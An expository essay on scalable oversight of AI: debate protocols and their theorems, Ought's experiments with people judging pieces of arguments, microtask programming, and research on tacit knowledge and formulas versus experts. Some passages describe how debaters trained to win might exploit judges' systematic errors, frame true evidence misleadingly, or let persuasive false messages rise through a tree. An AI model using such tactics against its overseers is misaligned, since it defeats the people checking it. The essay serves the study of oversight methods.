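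Spot checks can work even without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a single AI system that reports the result of a long computation, some of whose steps are human judgements. They call the computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements are wrong. If the result survives errors in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements, the number a checker needs to check is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if it survives errors in 1% of a million judgements, she needs to check on the order of 100, apart from factors that depend on how certain she wants to be. If the result depends on every judgement, she has to check them all. This is a special case of low sensitivity, but it doesn't require the assumptions that the two debaters are equally able and that one of them is honest, both of which Chen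 and colleagues doubt.

### Reading twenty bits of a debate

An earlier result seems much stronger. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues found that a judge can settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently while reading only a small part of the debate. For an input of $n$ bits, the number of bits the judge has to read is proportional to $\log n$. They put this at about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The result does not depend on stability.

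The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every intermediate step of the computation, such as the value at each gate of a logic circuit. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, its two input values and its output value. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge therefore reads about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

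The judge can't do much better. If she reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on what she has read so far, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ positions she could possibly read. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, those positions must include every bit, so she has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that choosing positions at random hardly helps.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about Bob. In the February result, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the faulty gate however hard it is to find, and the researchers count only what the judge reads. Similarly, someone who knows where a misprint is in a million-page book can direct the judge to it with a page number, which takes about 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know has to search the book.

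In the October result, Bob doesn't know where the false answer is, and the lower bound is on the number of questions he needs to ask to find it. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen point out that one human judgement could be enough in their setting too, but the debaters would then need computing time that grows like $q^d$. The February result limits how much time the judge needs, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can do the search. The February paper lists debaters with limited computing power and questions of human judgement among the open problems.

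### When the judge is wrong

All these debates end with a person judging a small piece, and the theorems mostly assume that this judgement is correct. Suppose that 17 of Alice's 66 papers share a statistical error that reviewers in the field always miss. However many papers Bob samples, the judge will approve every one. Repeating the question helps only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to each other.

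Irving (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The remedy assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob may then overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up despite this many wrong answers from the judge, as well as her own mistakes.

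It is hard to say which set of questions people's error rate should be measured on. People may misjudge only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet. But debaters are trained to win, which could lead them to ask strange questions that people often get wrong. Most of the questions in a debate could then come from that one in 1,000.

A reader asked Irving how to measure $\varepsilon$ without correct answers to compare with. He suggested using larger teams with more expertise and time to get more accurate answers to some questions. Alternatively, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing". That method would set $\varepsilon$ by how much caution developers can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

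Even a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes when AI systems learn from them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from her verdicts, whereas earlier theory had mostly assumed that debaters already know them. They constructed problems in which a learner makes only $m$ mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of $km$ mistakes if $k$ verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels add little more than $k$ mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, and Lechner and colleagues don't claim that typical problems behave this way.

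Researchers have run experiments on how people's biases affect their checking of AI systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that these biases can produce systematic errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way a debater presents true evidence can also influence how a judge interprets it. A rule that every statement must be accurate doesn't control what else the debater tells the judge.

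The theorems also require each subclaim to have a definite yes-or-no answer, which fuzzy subclaims lack. For example, there is often no definite answer to whether a paper "supports" a claim, perhaps because it found the effect in one group of patients and not in another. A two-thirds majority leaves room for 16 wrong answers out of 66, so occasional disagreements do no harm. But that margin doesn't help if reviewers are all too generous in the same way, which is the kind of systematic error that Bowkis and colleagues warn of in fuzzy tasks.

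The aggregation rule can be fuzzy too. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen assume that people can easily verify that the right answers to the subclaims give the right answer to the whole claim. But what most papers conclude may be unreliable, for example if researchers publish only their successes or if the studies depend on each other. Alice's claim could then be false even if Bob confirmed that she had reported all 99 papers correctly.

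### Does expert work have stable arguments?

Independent evidence is the most promising source of stability. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that if enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of an argument, the argument can be rebuilt to satisfy their original definition of stability. The rebuilding uses majority votes, following John von Neumann's method for correcting errors. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether stable arguments exist under weaker conditions and how often real questions come with enough independent evidence. They also aren't sure that people can recognise when evidence is independent, which a judge would have to do.

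Barnes, who had helped discover obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the theory but didn't think it should change people's views much about whether such arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. Under the corrected definition such arguments are possible but take a lot of computation, because $\rho$ is as large as the number of steps that have to be right. She also said the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. It keeps a false obfuscated argument from winning, but an honest debater with a long and delicate argument may still lose.

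Barnes saw some hope in the old physics debates, where the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that used more independent lines of evidence. A physicist might defend an answer by conservation of energy, by a direct calculation of forces and by a simple experiment, so that a mistake in one wouldn't matter much. But Barnes thinks an AI system could also know things without having any compact and stable argument for them. In an example she cites from Christiano, a system translates without having been given any translated texts. It might learn what a sentence means from patterns in a huge amount of writing, and have no short list of reasons for its translation.

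Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest that questions may divide into those that depend on every detail, like mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, like much of empirical science. Machines could check the first kind and debate could handle the second. They call this an optimistic hope. Much expert work mixes the two. For example, an engineer may estimate a load from many measurements and then use it in a calculation where one wrong sign ruins the result. A reviewer can spot-check the measurements but has to check the whole calculation.

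The first attempt to train AI systems in prover-estimator debate didn't get far enough to test any of this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) debate questions about long reading passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main runs, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so there was no stable decomposition. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, and say that larger models alone wouldn't fix it. Their evidence for this is weak, since they also list model size and computing power as limits of the study. They used shallow debates without deliberately hidden flaws, and they don't claim to have refuted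 the theory.

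## Experiments in which people saw only a piece

The theorems about debate assume that someone can find good pieces and that a person will judge the last one correctly. Neither assumption can be proved mathematically, so the research group Ought ran experiments with volunteers. It set out to test whether people can split any cognitive task into parts, and keep splitting those, until each part is self-contained and takes one person ten minutes.

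Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a program called Affable, in which a person answers questions by asking smaller ones and the program reuses the answers wherever they apply. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computable function. After he had worked through two short expressions, the program could evaluate all others without his help. People can therefore carry out any computation in tiny steps if somebody gives them simple rules to follow. But they needn't understand what they are computing, and nobody has such rules for most expert work. The harder question is whether people can find the pieces themselves and understand them well enough to get them right.

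### Ten minutes each

In relay programming, each player has ten minutes to work on a difficult puzzle and write notes for the next player, who continues from those notes. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper on iterated amplification, proposed the game with a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. The puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting the original. Shlegeris was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or over 1,500 players.

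The puzzle has a short solution. A program can sort the digits of every cube and count the matches, because cubes that are rearrangements of each other have the same sorted digits. A player who thinks of this can finish within her ten minutes, but otherwise she may leave a page of notes that don't help the next player solve it.

Ben Goldhaber ran the relays for Ought, using Project Euler puzzles, a shared document and a code editor. By Ought's count, 98 people signed up, and the players spent about 47 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

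Many of the 40 puzzles got little time, so solving four is a better result than it sounds. The players took 281 turns in all, or about seven per puzzle, but 15 puzzles had four turns or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes of work each. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so it's hard to tell whether splitting the work caused a failure. Most didn't know one another and couldn't tell whether the code they inherited was sound, and sometimes it wasn't. Players also needed several attempts to learn that the best use of a turn was often to tidy up for the next player. The more useful habits included restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for parts of the code and keeping a list of next steps.

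One participant gave a bleaker account to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, saying that the shared document was mostly useless and that players spent their turns trying to catch up and repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The account is second-hand, but Shah had predicted something very similar for easier puzzles before anyone played. If the account is right, some of the four solutions did not come from splitting the work. Goldhaber later said that there wasn't much to conclude about the scientific question, since the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been at fault.

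Ought also tried a more orderly method, in which people divided a question into a tree of subquestions. Groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations met for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions each person had about 90 seconds per piece. The groups finished only a few questions. A question that takes one reader five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, roughly 12 times as long.

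The organisers thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. They also came to think that the short time limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would be better. To save time, they introduced "oracles", people with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. This is sensible if the aim is to study the hardest splits, but it means that someone who has all the background information does part of the work. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

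### Judging one step of an argument

During 2019 Ought switched from splitting the work to splitting the checking. By October more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week in total on these experiments. Ought's study published in January 2020 used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert, which are short enough for one person to read in full. The researchers could therefore compare the verdict reached by people who each saw only a piece with that of someone who knew the whole text.

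An expert, who was an employee who had read the entire review, wrote a claim about it and had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Whether or not it was true, she then built an argument tree for it, with a few subclaims and quotations to support each. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument wherever possible. Each judge saw only one step, whereas in debate one judge usually sees the whole exchange. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming that the subclaims were true.

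The researchers analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. They collected 2,722 judgements in three versions of the task, in which judges saw the bare claim, the claim with quotations, or the full tree with subclaims. The full trees averaged about four steps. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. In a forced choice, they guessed right for 20 of the original 51 claims.

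Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the researchers had to decide how to combine their answers. They accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed, and a step passed if a chosen percentile of its judges' probabilities was above a chosen threshold. The results depended heavily on these two choices:

| A step in the full tree passes if | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
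| almost the lowest probability (the 1st percentile) is above 23% | 69% | 91% | 42% |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| the median is above 75% | 55% | 60% | 25% |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. At its best setting, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true. This caution suits a safety check, where accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. But the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered its precision to 83%. The researchers also chose the best setting after seeing the data, so the method would probably do worse on new reviews. A rule that rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

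Under the best setting, almost any judge can get a claim rejected, because one very low probability can fail a step and one failed step fails the claim. If each sound step passed 80% of the time, independently of the others, a four-step argument would lead to about 42% of true claims being accepted, as happened here. Ought hoped that trees with five levels would eventually do better than trees with two. If every claim has three subclaims, a five-level tree has 121 steps, and each sound step would have to pass 99.3% of the time just to keep accepting 42% of true claims. Deeper trees would therefore need much better judges, much easier steps, or arguments that can still be accepted after a few wrong verdicts.

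The study also did not show that the extra level helped. Judges who saw only the main claim and quotations reached 65% accuracy at their best setting, compared with 69% for judges who saw the full tree. Ought didn't consider this a clear difference, and some judges who saw full trees had more text to read.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations may well assume the activists are teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as a reader of the whole review can tell from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one activist has graduated from college.

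The researchers describe the pattern with probabilities. Let $S$ be the false claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text of the review. Then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The second expert was supposed to prevent this by quoting the passage that corrects the first impression. But he could quote only about 200 characters, and the relevant context could be spread across a 5,000-character review. Sometimes a slightly higher limit, such as 300 characters, would have been enough. When the correction depends on many small hints, though, someone has to read them all and explain what they mean together, and the judge has to either trust that explanation or read the review herself.

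Judges also failed to notice missing evidence. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited to see the film spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic view of history was reaching people. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges overlooked this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because he could answer only with quotations, and the review contains no statement that someone else's argument lacks evidence.

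The researchers looked closely at nine false claims that the method had accepted using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges had missed the absence of key evidence. Eight also contained steps that were too complicated, even though the tree was meant to make each step simple. Ought proposed letting the second expert write claims of his own, so that he could say "nothing here shows that the politics was what pleased the reviewer". That would probably help with the film about China, but it wouldn't help a judge who has to decide whether such an objection is fair without seeing the review.

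True claims could fail for a related reason. One reviewer wrote a sympathetic paragraph about the small humiliations a woman called Ruth suffers before she snaps. A reader can tell from the whole paragraph that the reviewer likes the film, but not from any single sentence. Six of the 12 wrongly rejected true claims rested on evidence that was indirect or ambiguous in this way. The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so better training would have prevented some of them.

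The experiments used one-page texts in ordinary English. The experts were employees who knew the purpose of the study, and they chose claims that they thought would suit a small tree. Results could be worse with harder texts, or better with practised judges and better instructions. Evans (2020), one of the researchers, announced the study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, later asked there whether it was the group's final update. He didn't find the experiments very conclusive, and he couldn't find the further ones the group had talked about.

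### Programming in pieces

Software researchers were meanwhile testing a similar idea, but their aim was to let volunteers contribute to a program without first spending days learning how it works. In microtask programming, a system gives each developer a small job, such as writing a few lines of one function, designed for someone who knows nothing about the rest of the program.

In 2014, LaToza, Towne and colleagues described a system of this kind, CrowdCode, in *Microtask Programming*. Twelve people worked for a total of 14.25 hours on part of a library for playing checkers. They sat in separate rooms and communicated only through the system. They completed 265 microtasks and wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests, but didn't finish the game.

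The designers first tried tasks that spanned several functions, such as finding the cause of a bug. These were fragile because other people might be changing the same functions during the search, and it was hard to tell whether anyone had found the bug. So the designers restricted each task to one function or test, and let only one person at a time work on it. When someone changed what a function needed as input, the system created new tasks to update everything that used it. The designers also ruled out functions that alter shared data or interact with the outside world. A developer could then check a function locally, judging it entirely by what it returned for each input.

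LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues (2018) tested a later version, also under the title *Microtask Programming*. Two small crowds completed 1,008 microtasks and produced 490 lines of code and 149 tests. Developers submitted their first piece within 15 minutes, and every type of task took less than five minutes on average. The system had to create tasks as the work went along, because nobody can list them all beforehand. For example, before a function and its test are written, nobody can know from the requirements that the function will fail the test.

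We can't tell from any of this what is lost by splitting work, because nobody did the same work in the ordinary way. Aghayi and LaToza (2022) made that comparison in *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*. They randomly assigned 28 developers either to work alone or to join one of two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to program the same part of an online shop. The researchers then counted how many of 39 required behaviours worked, using tests that the developers couldn't see.

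The crowds got 29.5 behaviours working on average, and the people working alone got 5.28, so seven times as many people did about 5.6 times as much. Each crowd member produced 1.2 working behaviours per hour, compared with 1.6 for someone working alone. Four reviewers who didn't know which group had written the code rated the crowds' work slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

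A loss of about a quarter per person is far smaller than the twelvefold slowdown with the reading questions. Programming has a large advantage because developers can run the code. The crowds also spent a lot of effort catching mistakes. Aghayi and LaToza counted 224 reviews of other people's work, 89 of which ended in rejection. Only 54% of the code that crowd members submitted remained at the end of the session.

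But the most important difference is that the crowds didn't have to divide the problem, whereas people in the relays had to find the pieces themselves in ten minutes, without understanding the whole. The experimenters had already split the shop into nine services and described in detail what each should do, including how to handle particular error messages. The solo developers got the same descriptions, so the comparison was fair, but it leaves out the work of preparing the pieces. In an industrial project that Aghayi and LaToza cite, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks on this before six crowd workers spent four weeks building a web application. Together, these studies show that people can do good work on pieces when someone who understands the whole has prepared them.

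### Does one unsplittable task spoil the plan?

Wentworth thought nobody should have needed an experiment to predict that the relays would fail. In 2022 he argued that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing up thinking. He presented this as a one-sided rant, less kind than his considered opinion. He acknowledged that many problems divide well, as assembly lines show, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he made a serious argument that a plan that relies on splitting to make AI safe has to split every part of the problem, and every part of those parts. The plan fails if people can't divide even one of them without missing something crucial.

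Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and who relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to get a much better contract than the two of them would together. He argued that companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution.

An engineer who joined the discussion had a similar experience with hardware. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others know. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, or to discover that the customer never needed the feature. A person who sees only the laser won't think of either. He thought the project would collapse if a hundred people, each spending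 a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

Others pointed out that large companies exist and usually accomplish more than small ones. Wentworth replied that 100 people can do more than one, if only because each can do a whole job. Factored cognition needs the group to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work, which is a much stronger requirement.

His argument about the single unsplittable task is sound if the plan allows no exceptions. A company that finds such a task can give it to one good engineer for a month. People who check AI systems could do the same, if such tasks are few and somebody recognises them in time. Iterated amplification has less room for such exceptions, because the model needs to learn from many examples of people working on their pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, understood Christiano to be limiting each person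 to about a day for this reason. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to this training method than to a review in which people can spend as long as they need on a few hard parts.

Yudkowsky had raised objections in 2018. He asked Christiano to imagine people clever enough to learn algebra in a day, but who start out knowing only arithmetic and stop work when the day is over. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He chose this example because it has no simple metaphor that one person could pass on to the next. He suspected that they could succeed only by operating an intelligent program that none of them understood.

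That would also defeat the purpose of having people in the system. Yudkowsky compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The room may speak Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the meal he likes. Honest, well-meaning people likewise can't keep a large computation honest if none of them can tell what it is for. Affable shows that question-answering can run any program, which gives this worry some support.

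Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He hoped to combine people in ways that make them more capable without introducing a search for solutions that nobody intended. He also thought that people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by finding and trying simple tasks on which they expected different results.

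The relays weren't such a task. Wentworth expected them to fail because he thought the approach was hopeless. Shah also expected failure on hard puzzles but remained fairly optimistic about the approach, so the result gave neither much reason to change his mind. Shah was counting on much larger trees and on participants with time to develop a shared method. If every question leads to two more, 100 levels of splitting correspond to about $2^{100}$ workers, far more than any human organisation could employ. Another defender of the approach accepted that it might work even if nobody could ever show a small group solving a hard textbook exercise this way. If so, small experiments with people can't refute the approach, or do much to support it even when they succeed.

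Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that things change at some enormous size. He accepted one of Shah's points: copies of a single AI system can all use the same elaborate method of cooperation, so its designers have to work it out only once, while a human organisation has to train every new employee. But he said that if the plan depends on such a method, testing it on people should be a high priority.

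Dai gave a different reason to question the comparison with companies. Economists explain much of the waste in organisations by conflicts of interest, as when employees claim credit for other people's work. Copies of one helpful person would have no such conflicts and could supply almost unlimited free labour, so Wentworth needed to explain why they would still fail. Dai was also sceptical of the approach but thought Wentworth was too confident.

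Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same goals, and they still had many coordination problems. Even without selfishness, it is hard to know whose contribution mattered and how much a request will burden someone else. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic whose members trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules. They solved the problem by letting anyone do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations had taken so long because nobody knew how much an outing was worth to someone else, and copies of one person working on different pieces would have the same difficulty.

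Wentworth also feared that large trees would select for persuasive messages. Someone far down the tree might ignore her question and send up an urgent warning instead. If the warning is convincing, the person above passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree there will be many such messages, and the ones people are most inclined to repeat will reach the top, even if everyone is honestly doing their best. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree of people who could run frequent experiments, which could expose false messages.

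## What experts leave out, and when checklists do better

The crowds of programmers did well because somebody who understood the whole online shop had already written down what each part should do. In many fields, nobody can write complete instructions like these, because much of what experts know is tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell.

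Experts leave things out for several reasons. A surgeon may skip a step she could describe because it seems obvious to her, and an interviewer can recover it. She may also be unable to explain how hard to push an instrument, although she does it correctly every day. Other knowledge belongs to a community and not to any one member, and the sociologist Harry Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. Taber, reviewing Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), explains that for Collins this knowledge is located in society and individuals live off it like parasites. A cyclist can learn to balance alone, but how she should ride in traffic depends on what other road users expect, so a written rule for it stops working when those expectations change.

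### Building a laser from written instructions

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to copy it. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although there were plenty of papers and several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two groups had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. Someone who had already built the simplest version, however, could build another in a few days.

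In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what the papers lacked. A physicist who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a big, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. One who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Every connection would match the diagram, so someone who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

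Experts also passed on requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A checker who relied on the experts' description would have rejected the banister rail and approved the long wire.

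Not all of these gaps were tacit knowledge. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". Collins also chose a new field where the missing knowledge was easy to see, and he says the field is untypical of science. Once somebody discovers that the wire's length matters, anyone can write "keep the wire short". The builders' main difficulty was that even the experts didn't know which facts were worth mentioning. One of them had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. The builders could at least see whether their laser worked, so they knew when something was missing.

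### How much surgeons leave out

Researchers have measured such gaps with cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods in which an analyst takes an expert through a task and asks what she noticed and decided at each point. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed them, drew up lists of the essential steps and decisions, and checked how many of these the surgeons had described while teaching:

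| | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers.

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts who taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on average. In interviews, prompting raised the share of items they described from 44% to 66% of the full list, which the researchers had compiled from several surgeons. Similarly, in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), surgeons who gave an unaided description of an emergency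 repair to an artery in the thigh left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

These percentages are less exact than they look because the researchers had to write the lists themselves. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard for a colonoscopy, so they relied on their own three experts and a single analyst. Other experts might have produced a longer or shorter list. Still, in both procedures with separate figures for decisions and actions, surgeons left out a larger share of the decisions. This is a problem for anyone checking their work from a list, since it is easier to see that a surgeon made a cut than to see why she made it there.

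A fuller list seems to help trainees. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching of the neck operation or to teaching based on interviews with six experts. Surgeons who didn't know each trainee's group then watched the trainees operate on a model. The interview group averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.14. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, so the interview group had practised with something close to the marking scheme. We can't tell from this trial how much of the gain would carry over to patients.

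Making such lists is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that theirs took about 30 hours for one routine procedure. The finished list includes items such as deciding how much one can push without causing harm. From this, a trainee learns that there is a decision to make, but not how hard is too hard. An experienced surgeon watching a colleague could judge that item, but a layperson with the same list couldn't.

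Experts can sometimes explain more than they think. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers asked them about particular babies and found a range of signs, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. The researchers could turn the nurses' intuition into a list partly because blood tests separately showed which babies were ill.

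### When a formula beats the expert

Dividing a judgement into parts often makes it more accurate, even though writing expertise down can lose some of it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at university or whether a patient would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only some of the information that the clinicians had.

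Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define clinical and mechanical prediction by how each combines the data. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion, while in the mechanical method a fixed rule, such as an equation, produces the conclusion. Comparing the two therefore tests the way the data are combined.

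*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was better in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians were better in eight, and there was no real difference in 65. According to *Structured data vs. unstructured data in machine learning prediction models*, clinicians who judge suicide risk without a structured method may do no better than chance at saying which of two patients would attempt suicide, while structured questionnaires would be right about 70% to 80% of the time.

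Checklists can do better than experts mainly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained no knowledge the clinician lacked, but it gave the same test result the same weight every time, while the clinician might judge the same patient differently on another day.

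The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the weights in a formula often hardly matter. Even a formula that counts every factor equally can beat experts, if someone has chosen sensible factors and knows whether each makes the outcome more or less likely. Choosing the factors still takes expertise, and measuring them may too. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* includes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which three pathologists examined 193 biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their ratings of the separate features did.

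Experts can judge each factor in a decision separately and leave a formula to combine their judgments. This works best when each factor counts in the same direction whatever the others are. A formula that adds points for a high dose of a drug and for a low body weight will mislead a doctor if the high dose is dangerous only for light patients. Someone has to notice that interaction and add it to the formula.

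Splitting an estimate can also make it worse. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared direct guesses of unknown quantities with guesses people made by multiplying several parts. Splitting helped when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made estimates less accurate.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose someone estimates how many haircuts a country's hairdressers give in a year by multiplying three numbers, each of which is typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of

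$$2^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 3.3$$

Splitting an estimate into parts helps only if people know the parts much better than they know the whole. It can help when a direct guess could easily be off by a factor of 10. But suppose someone can guess the height of a building to within 20%. If she instead multiplies the number of storeys by the height of a storey, and each of those is also off by 20%, her error rises to about 28%.

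We can't easily tell how far the results on formulas apply to a particular expert. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* points out that many reviews combine findings from finance, medicine, psychology and education, and that simple rules of thumb have sometimes beaten statistical models. A doctor therefore can't conclude from the average result in these reviews that she should trust a formula over her own diagnosis.

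### When to trust an expert who can't explain

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying skilled firefighters and other experts. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

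An experienced fire commander meets both conditions when he senses that a building is about to collapse. A stock picker doesn't, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Long-term political forecasters don't either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

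An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right. She can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

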